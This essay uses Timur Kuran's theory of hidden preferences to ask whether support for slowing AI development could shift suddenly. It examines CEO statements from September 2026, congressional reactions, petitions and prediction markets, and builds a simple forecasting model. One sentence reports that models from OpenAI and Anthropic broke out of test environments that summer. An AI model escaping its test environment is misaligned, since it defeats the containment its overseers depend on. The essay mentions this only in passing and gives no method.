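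Most of what looked like a newly revealed secret was already public. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, had left Google that spring to speak freely about its dangers. Anyone who had followed the subject already knew what Coxon's colleagues feared, but more people were now paying attention.

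Anthropic is also a poor place to look for hidden support for restraint, because its leaders share much of the fear. An employee who thought the danger was exaggerated might be less comfortable saying so there. Employees have the most reason to hide their support at companies whose leaders oppose restraint, and little is known about what those employees think.

Advisers and campaigners may hold back too. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged people to state their real beliefs about AI "loudly and often", especially if they work in AI policy. He argued that listeners take the danger more seriously when the speaker seems unashamed of believing in it. On this view, people in AI policy mistake their own discomfort at disagreeing with the consensus for evidence that others would react badly. Their silence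 makes the belief look stranger than it is, which gives others a reason to stay silent.

The essay is good evidence that one well-connected person had repeatedly met this kind of caution, but weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Some people in the field admitted they had been more guarded than they now wished, while others knew of hardly anyone who held back for lack of courage. A person who puts the risk at 25 percent may also sound less alarmed than Soares because they are less alarmed.

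### Nine hours in September

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to pace development. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company also builds advanced AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m.

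This looks like a textbook cascade, and executives have a strong reason to wait for one another. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, but it loses much less if they slow down too. Executives' thresholds therefore come from competition, and they can say openly that they would slow down if others did. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China.

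But the executives were following one another less than the order of their statements suggests. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), OpenAI had said days before Amodei's essay that it would support international rules on when development should slow or stop. Altman had also told an interviewer on the Friday that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public because it had too much safety work to do. Musk's support was less of a change than Berkowitz suggested, since Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause. All four had also seen the alarming news that summer that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments, and they may have been responding to that as much as to one another.

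Others disagreed just as openly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should make its own technology safe. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, said no new laws were needed. Both would lose money from a slowdown, so their stated opinions match their interests, and there is no sign that either secretly wanted restraint. A forecaster who assumed that every opponent secretly supported restraint would repeat the error of seeing a possible revolution in every quiet country.

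### Signatures and legislators

Public statements leave a dated record of who has spoken out. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which Musk signed, began with over 1,000 names and eventually collected more than 30,000. In October 2025 the institute published a second statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. It began with about 800 signatories and had more than 100,000 by the end of the year. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it, including the three who had signed the statement on extinction.

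In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has asked members of both houses of Parliament to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Its public list of supporters grew by about two names a week in 2025, from fewer than 20 early in the year to more than 100 of the roughly 1,450 members by December.

Counts of signatures can easily be mistaken for cascades. Few people withdraw a signature, so the total almost always rises. A legislator may sign because others have made it safe, because a campaigner was persuasive, or because nobody had asked before. Only someone who already agreed and was afraid to say so fits Kuran's theory. ControlAI's list would look much the same if its staff had held two successful meetings a week. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know what legislators thought before anyone approached them.

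The reaction in Washington was much faster. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) described three senators from opposite ends of the debate backing the same bill.

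Some of these legislators may have been worried for years. They had reason to be careful, because AI investors and executives were spending tens of millions of dollars on the midterms to elect candidates friendly to the industry. Legislators still feared that money on 11 September, but by then voters were asking questions and an election was less than two months off. Under that pressure, legislators who had never thought much about AI would also have spoken up, so the rush of statements does not show that legislators had been hiding their views.

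In the clearest case of concealment in Solender's report, a legislator hid disagreement with Coxon rather than support for him. This senior Democrat on a congressional committee would comment on Coxon only anonymously, and said, "I think he's wrong." The same legislator supported setting up a special committee on AI, partly so that other members' staff would not have to spend time learning about it. A count of public supporters of action on AI could therefore have included this person.

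For the three groups, the conditions stand as follows:

| Condition | General public | AI company staff and executives | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hide what they want | Mostly fails | Held for some staff in 2024; present extent unmeasured | A few signs, in both directions |
| People are readier to act if others do | Unmeasured | Holds for executives | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Outsiders cannot see thresholds | Holds | Partly fails, because executives state some of their terms | Holds |

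Researchers could fill some of the gaps with a *list experiment*. They would give half of a company's staff four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agreed with. The other half would get the same four plus a fifth, such as "My company should slow down". If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 percent must agree with the fifth, though nobody has revealed an opinion on it. The difference between that figure and the share who say so openly would measure concealment. No one appears to have done this with AI company staff or legislators.

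### How a change of policy differs from a revolution

Opponents of AI companies do not face prison or gunfire. A few thousand people risk losing a job, shares or access to officials, but everyone else can speak freely. Americans can also vote in secret, so they don't need to see a crowd before expressing a private preference. But they vote for candidates rather than policies, so someone who wants restraint cannot vote for it if both candidates ignore it or both promise it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

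People can also change their public positions in small steps. In Kuran's model, citizens must choose between the government and the opposition, but a member of Congress can support a rule on data centres, a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, or a full pause. Proposals of all three kinds were circulating in September 2026. Support for mild measures gives observers some warning before support for strong ones appears, as partial dissent does under a dictatorship.

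The greatest difference is that a law needs more than expressed support. A dictator can fall in an evening if soldiers stop obeying, but in the US Senate 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill, so one with 59 open supporters may still fail. The president can veto what Congress passes. House leaders also decide what the House votes on, and when Solender wrote, it was due to meet on only four more days before the election and its leaders had shown little urgency. A shift in opinion that would bring down a dictatorship could therefore leave a bill stuck in committee. On the other hand, a few officials can sometimes restrict a technology without any cascade, while the public is hardly paying attention.

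Restraint may also have to spread across several countries. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) describes policymakers around the world as divided over Amodei's proposal, and Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about AI's future. Governments have thresholds too, since each may accept limits only if its rivals do. A shift in one country can trigger shifts in countries linked to it, as in the model by Brummitt and colleagues, but one large country that refuses can hold the others back.

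### Hidden doubts

Supporters of restraint may sometimes hide their views, but so may people who have come under pressure to support it. By September 2026, a Democrat in Congress had little to gain by calling the warnings exaggerated. Executives had their own reasons to sound worried. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their statements were an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or an election ploy. His test is fair in principle, because slowing down requires a greater sacrifice than endorsing it. In practice it is too strict, because an executive may sincerely want to slow down but only if competitors do the same.

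Suppose 60 of 100 legislators publicly support strict limits on AI. Forty of them mean it, and the other 20 support the limits only because they are afraid of looking reckless. Perhaps two years then pass without a disaster, or a Chinese company takes the lead. A few of the 20 say the danger was overstated, nobody punishes them, and the rest of the 20 follow. Public support drops from 60 to 40 although nobody's private opinion has changed. Some of the sincere supporters may then go quiet because the cause looks lost, which would lower the total further.

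An observer who saw only the 60 public supporters could not tell this legislature from one in which all 60 were sincere, or one in which another 20 privately agreed and were waiting to say so. Knowing that some people hide their views on AI is therefore a reason to expect larger swings in expressed support, but it is no reason to expect the next swing to be upward if we don't know who is hiding what.

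## Forecasting a sudden shift in support for restraining AI

Kuran's argument rules out predicting the date of a sudden shift. But a forecaster who cannot see who is hiding which views can still estimate the chance of a shift within a stated period, for example as "about one in five within five years". The forecaster has to decide beforehand what would count as a shift.

### Choosing an event

What powerful people said about AI shifted in September 2026, when AI executives and members of Congress spoke out within days of one another. Public opinion and the law had not yet shifted. Opinion on the pace of AI had barely moved since February, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Dario Amodei's essay.

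People can score a forecast only if it names an event and a deadline. Here are three examples:

- **A law.** By 31 December 2027, the US president signs a law that makes companies wait at least 60 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. (Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days on 30 November 2026.)
- **A treaty.** By 1 January 2030, the United States and China sign a treaty that requires each to tell the other about large training runs.
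- **A change in opinion.** Within some 12-month period before 2029, the share of Americans who tell Gallup that AI or technology is the country's most important problem rises by at least 10 percentage points.

A forecasting question about a poll should require a change too large to be chance. Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2025, according to Gallup?* asked whether more than 13 percent of Americans would say that AI does more good than harm. In May 2025, traders on Manifold, who bet play money, put the probability at 44 percent. The share was 12 percent, according to Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* Chance alone could easily move such a share by almost 3 points between two polls of 1,000 people each, so neither this result nor a rise to 14 percent would be good evidence of a change in opinion.

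### Ripe conditions and sufficient shocks

In Kuran's model, a quiet society has a revolution if it has a tipping point and something pushes it past that point. A forecaster can estimate these separately. Let p be the chance that conditions are ripe, meaning that a large enough shock would set off a cascade of open support for restraining AI. Let λ be the average number of sufficient shocks a year if conditions are ripe. If shocks arrive at random, then

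chance of a shift within t years = p × (1 − e^(−λt)).

Suppose that p is 30 percent and λ is 0.25, or one sufficient shock every four years. The chance of a shift is then

0.30 × (1 − e^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.066, or 6.6 percent, within one year, and

0.30 × (1 − e^(−1.25)) ≈ 0.21, or 21 percent, within five.

The figure of 0.25 has some basis. In the four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, there were two great waves of alarm about AI, in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026. If half of such waves were strong enough to start a cascade when conditions were ripe, a sufficient shock would come once every four years on average, or 0.25 times a year. The 30 percent is a guess, because nobody has measured the thresholds of voters, company staff or legislators.

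If three years pass without a shift, the chance that conditions are ripe falls to

0.30 × e^(−0.75) / (0.30 × e^(−0.75) + 0.70) ≈ 0.17, or 17 percent.

The probability that hidden support exists falls no further after three quiet years because, even under ripe conditions, there is a 47 percent chance that no sufficient shock arrives in that time. A critic who then says the hidden support never existed is probably right, but that was already probable at the start.

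The results depend heavily on the inputs:

| Chance that conditions are ripe | Sufficient shocks a year | Shift within 1 year | Shift within 5 years | Chance that conditions are ripe after 3 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 2.9% | 12% | 24% |
| 30% | 0.25 | 6.6% | 21% | 17% |
| 30% | 1 | 19% | 30% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 0.25 | 13% | 43% | 41% |

Reasonable people could hold any of these views, and their forecasts for the next year would range from 2 to 19 percent. Over a longer period, the frequency of shocks matters less. If there is only a 30 percent chance that conditions are ripe for a shift, the chance of one never exceeds 30 percent, however many shocks occur.

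The formula also assumes that conditions stay as they are, which is doubtful for a technology that changes this fast. If unripe conditions become ripe at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that conditions are ripe after three quiet years is about 34 percent, higher than at the start. Conditions could also become less ripe, for example if people came to see fear of AI as a Democratic view.

A law needs a further step. Suppose a shift in support would give the 60-day law a 30 percent chance of passing within the five years, and that without a shift it has a 5 percent chance. Its overall chance is

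0.21 × 0.30 + 0.79 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10, or 10 percent.

About four of those ten points come from cases in which Congress acts without any cascade.

### What people expected in 2023 and 2024

The essay *AI scares and changing public beliefs* appeared in spring 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had made headlines for its odd and aggressive behaviour. Its writer had hoped to leave the dangers of AI to specialists, but expected further scares to shift public opinion. The writer also warned that clumsy persuasion could divide people by party, as had happened with climate change.

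Both expectations look fairly accurate. Concern about the pace of AI has grown since 2023, and liberals and conservatives have moved apart. But the essay gave no figure or deadline, so a rise of two points by 2040 would also have counted as a success.

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023), published that May, contains forecasts that people can check. They came from a two-day workshop where Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 AI specialists and experienced forecasters. On average, five or six of them answered each question.

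| Event | Median forecast, May 2023 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report large training runs, by 2026 | 15% | Ordered in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Limits on computing power, by 2027 | 15% | Has not happened |
| Three of the largest AI labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Open to dispute |
| US–China treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs, by 2030 | 16% | Has not happened |

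President Joe Biden created the reporting rule by executive order less than six months after the workshop. Events with a 15 percent chance do sometimes happen, so this does not prove the participants wrong. But the rule came from a few officials rather than from a cascade of public support, and President Trump cancelled it just as easily.

The question about a joint commitment is hard to score. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. On 29 September 2026, the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. A participant who had answered yes could cite either agreement, but one who had answered no could object that neither set a definite limit.

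The workshop also estimated the likelihood of a shock separately from the likelihood of a response. Participants put the chance of limits on computing power by 2025 at 30 percent if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and 10 percent otherwise. A catastrophe counted as moderate if it led a head of state or senior minister of a major power to express concern in public. They thought one was 80 percent likely by 2030, which implies a rate of about 0.24 a year. That is close to the rate in the calculation above, but given their 30 percent estimate, participants evidently thought most such catastrophes would not lead to limits by 2025.

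In late 2024, the blog post *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* (From the New World) forecast a cascade in the opposite direction, declaring that "the preference cascade is coming" for AI safety. News reports had just suggested that building larger models was bringing smaller gains, and California's governor had rejected a bill to regulate advanced AI. The writer took both as signs that people would soon stop pretending to believe in the danger.

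The essay gave no date, probability or test. A reader who judged it in early 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order, might have called it prophetic. By December 2026, when the heads of the leading labs were asking for binding rules, it looked badly wrong. Its writer could still say that the cascade is coming. But the essay described such cascades as reversals that take "a matter of weeks", and in two years there had been no such reversal in concern about AI safety.

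The same essay said the movement's errors were clear "in hindsight (and for many like myself, in foresight too)". The writer recorded no earlier probability there, so readers cannot check the claim of foresight.

### Prices for pauses, treaties and public attention

Forecasters long thought a pause by an AI company very unlikely. In *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), Metaculus asked whether one of the three would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The 85 forecasters put the probability at 2.5 percent. In May 2025, Manifold traders put it at 12 percent in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. None of the companies announced a pause in time, which slightly favours the lower figure.

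A broader market on the exchange Kalshi pays out if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses any AI training or development for safety reasons before 2027, as verified by The New York Times. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a 13 percent chance in June 2026. Prices were much higher after the alarm of September. On 10 October, traders on Polymarket gave Anthropic a 40 percent chance of pausing training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

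On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The announcement came eleven months too late for the Metaculus question and a month after Polymarket's deadline. It is also unclear whether the delay counts as a pause. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between models. Another replied that the company was also moving researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, which is costly. The outcome of the Kalshi market may depend on how a newspaper words its report.

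Kalshi also bars anyone with confidential information about an event from trading on it. This is fair to other traders, but it excludes staff who know whether their company is about to pause. The price therefore leaves out much of the hidden information that Kuran thought most important.

Treaty forecasts have been steadier. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19 percent chance of such a treaty by 2030, 30 percent by 2035 and 40 percent by 2040. These figures imply a chance of nearly 5 percent a year until 2030 and about 3 percent a year after that. So the forecasters thought a treaty quite possible but had little idea when it would come. A month later, the forecasts for 2030 and 2035 were 16 and 25 percent, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave a 6 percent chance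 of a US–China agreement restricting frontier research before 2027, but hardly anyone had traded on it.

The best forecasting questions about public opinion are based on Gallup's regular poll asking Americans to name the country's most important problem, because people answer in their own words. In December 2024, Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* gave a 69 percent chance that more than 0.5 percent of Americans would name technology at the end of 2025. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* put the share at 1.15 percent. Both forecasts seem to have been too high, since a Metaculus forecaster noted in 2026 that less than 0.5 percent of Americans still named any technology issue.

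Forecasters nevertheless expect a jump. In August 2025, Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) estimated that 19.3 percent would name AI or technology in January 2028. By July 2026 the estimate had dropped to 11.7 percent, still more than twenty times the recent level. This is a forecast of a sudden shift that anyone will be able to check in early 2028.

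### Which signals are informative

A signal is informative if it is much more likely to appear when conditions are ripe than when they are not. If the chance that conditions are ripe starts at 30 percent, a signal that is twice as likely to appear when they are ripe raises it to 46 percent, and one that is ten times as likely raises it to 81 percent. A signal that is equally likely either way leaves it at 30 percent.

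Executives' statements are weak signals by this standard. An executive may call for rules out of fear, to reassure voters or, as David Sacks suspects, to burden smaller rivals. A six-week delay is stronger evidence of sincerity, because Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay shows only what one company will do alone, and a cascade depends on what the others do next.

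Signatures from staff are more useful, because employees of AI companies have something to lose. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July 2026 that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. The 2024 staff letter on the right to warn had thirteen signatories. Six weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, anyone who compared the two letters could see that far more employees were now willing to speak.

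The importance of this warning is easy to exaggerate now. The open letter of March 2023 gathered far more signatures than it did, and no pause followed. A forecaster needs to count the letters that led to nothing as well as the one that came before September 2026.

The most valuable signals would reveal thresholds, meaning how many others must act before a person or company will. A senator reveals one by promising to vote for a pause if ten colleagues do, and a company reveals one by promising to stop if two named rivals stop. Pollsters could survey legislators' staff anonymously, asking how many other members would have to support a bill before their own member did. The answers would be imperfect, but legislators vote on bills regularly, so their staff can judge this better than Iranians in 1977 could have judged when they would join an uprising.

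Improving the signals available to forecasters will help more than improving the forecasters themselves. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Anyone can therefore get a new estimate every week at little cost. But he lists as a remaining challenge conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. How a shock would affect support for restraint is one such question. AI systems also have no more access than anyone else to opinions that legislators have shared with no one.

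### Publishing a forecast and keeping it

Publishing a forecast could change support for restraining AI, because executives and legislators are trying to guess what others will do. If a company reads that a rival has a 40 percent chance of pausing, it has less to fear from pausing too. The same figure could lead investors who oppose a pause to spend more on lobbying. In a prediction market with few traders, a campaigner could cheaply push up the price and then cite it as evidence that support is growing.

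Forecasters can limit this problem by sealing some forecasts until the deadline. They should still write down and date them, because hindsight bias distorts memory.

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, could serve as a model. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people made forecasts about AI in 2025, including one on the Gallup question. They could not revise their forecasts afterwards. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results jointly with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

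Forecasters should record their reasons as well as their numbers. Andrei Amalrik forecast a Soviet collapse, and we can judge his forecast fairly only because he also wrote down his reason, a war with China that never happened. Someone who expects Congress to restrict AI because of a disaster should get less credit if Congress acts because of unemployment instead.

Writing both possible histories before the outcome is known also helps. If the 60-day law passes by the end of 2027, historians will cite the polls, the letter from 1,134 employees and the executives' appeals. If it fails, they will cite the industry's money, competition with China and voters' greater interest in the economy. All these facts were available in December 2026. An observer who looks at both lists and gives the law a 10 percent chance will find it harder to say later that either result was obvious.

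Reports from the time can serve the same purpose. Two days after the executives' statements, Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, asked whether the statements were really a turning point and noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development. Two days after that, Huamani described an industry divided over a coordinated slowdown. If Congress passes strict limits, these articles will be evidence that the outcome was still in doubt in September.

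### An excuse for failed predictions

The objection that Kuran's theory can fit any outcome also applies to forecasts based on it. If no shift comes, a forecaster can always say that the right shock never arrived. The writer who expected a cascade against AI safety could use the same excuse.

The objection is sound against anyone who predicts a cascade without a deadline, and it partly applies to the calculation above. With a 30 percent chance of ripe conditions and 0.25 sufficient shocks a year, there is a 72 percent chance that ten years will pass without a shift, so ten such years would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

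Ten quiet years would, however, help to decide between that forecaster and a more confident one. Someone who put the chance of ripe conditions at 90 percent, and assumed the same rate of shocks, would have given ten quiet years only a 17 percent chance. Such a decade would therefore favour the more cautious forecaster by about four to one. The confident forecaster could not explain this away by saying that shocks are unpredictable, having already allowed for that in the forecast.

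Forecasters can also be tested without waiting ten years if they make many smaller forecasts about company pauses, votes in Congress, staff letters and Gallup's monthly figures. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 separate events a 6.6 percent chance, about seven should happen. If none happen, or 25 do, the forecaster has made a mistake that cannot be excused by unforeseeable timing, unless the events were so closely linked that they amounted to one.
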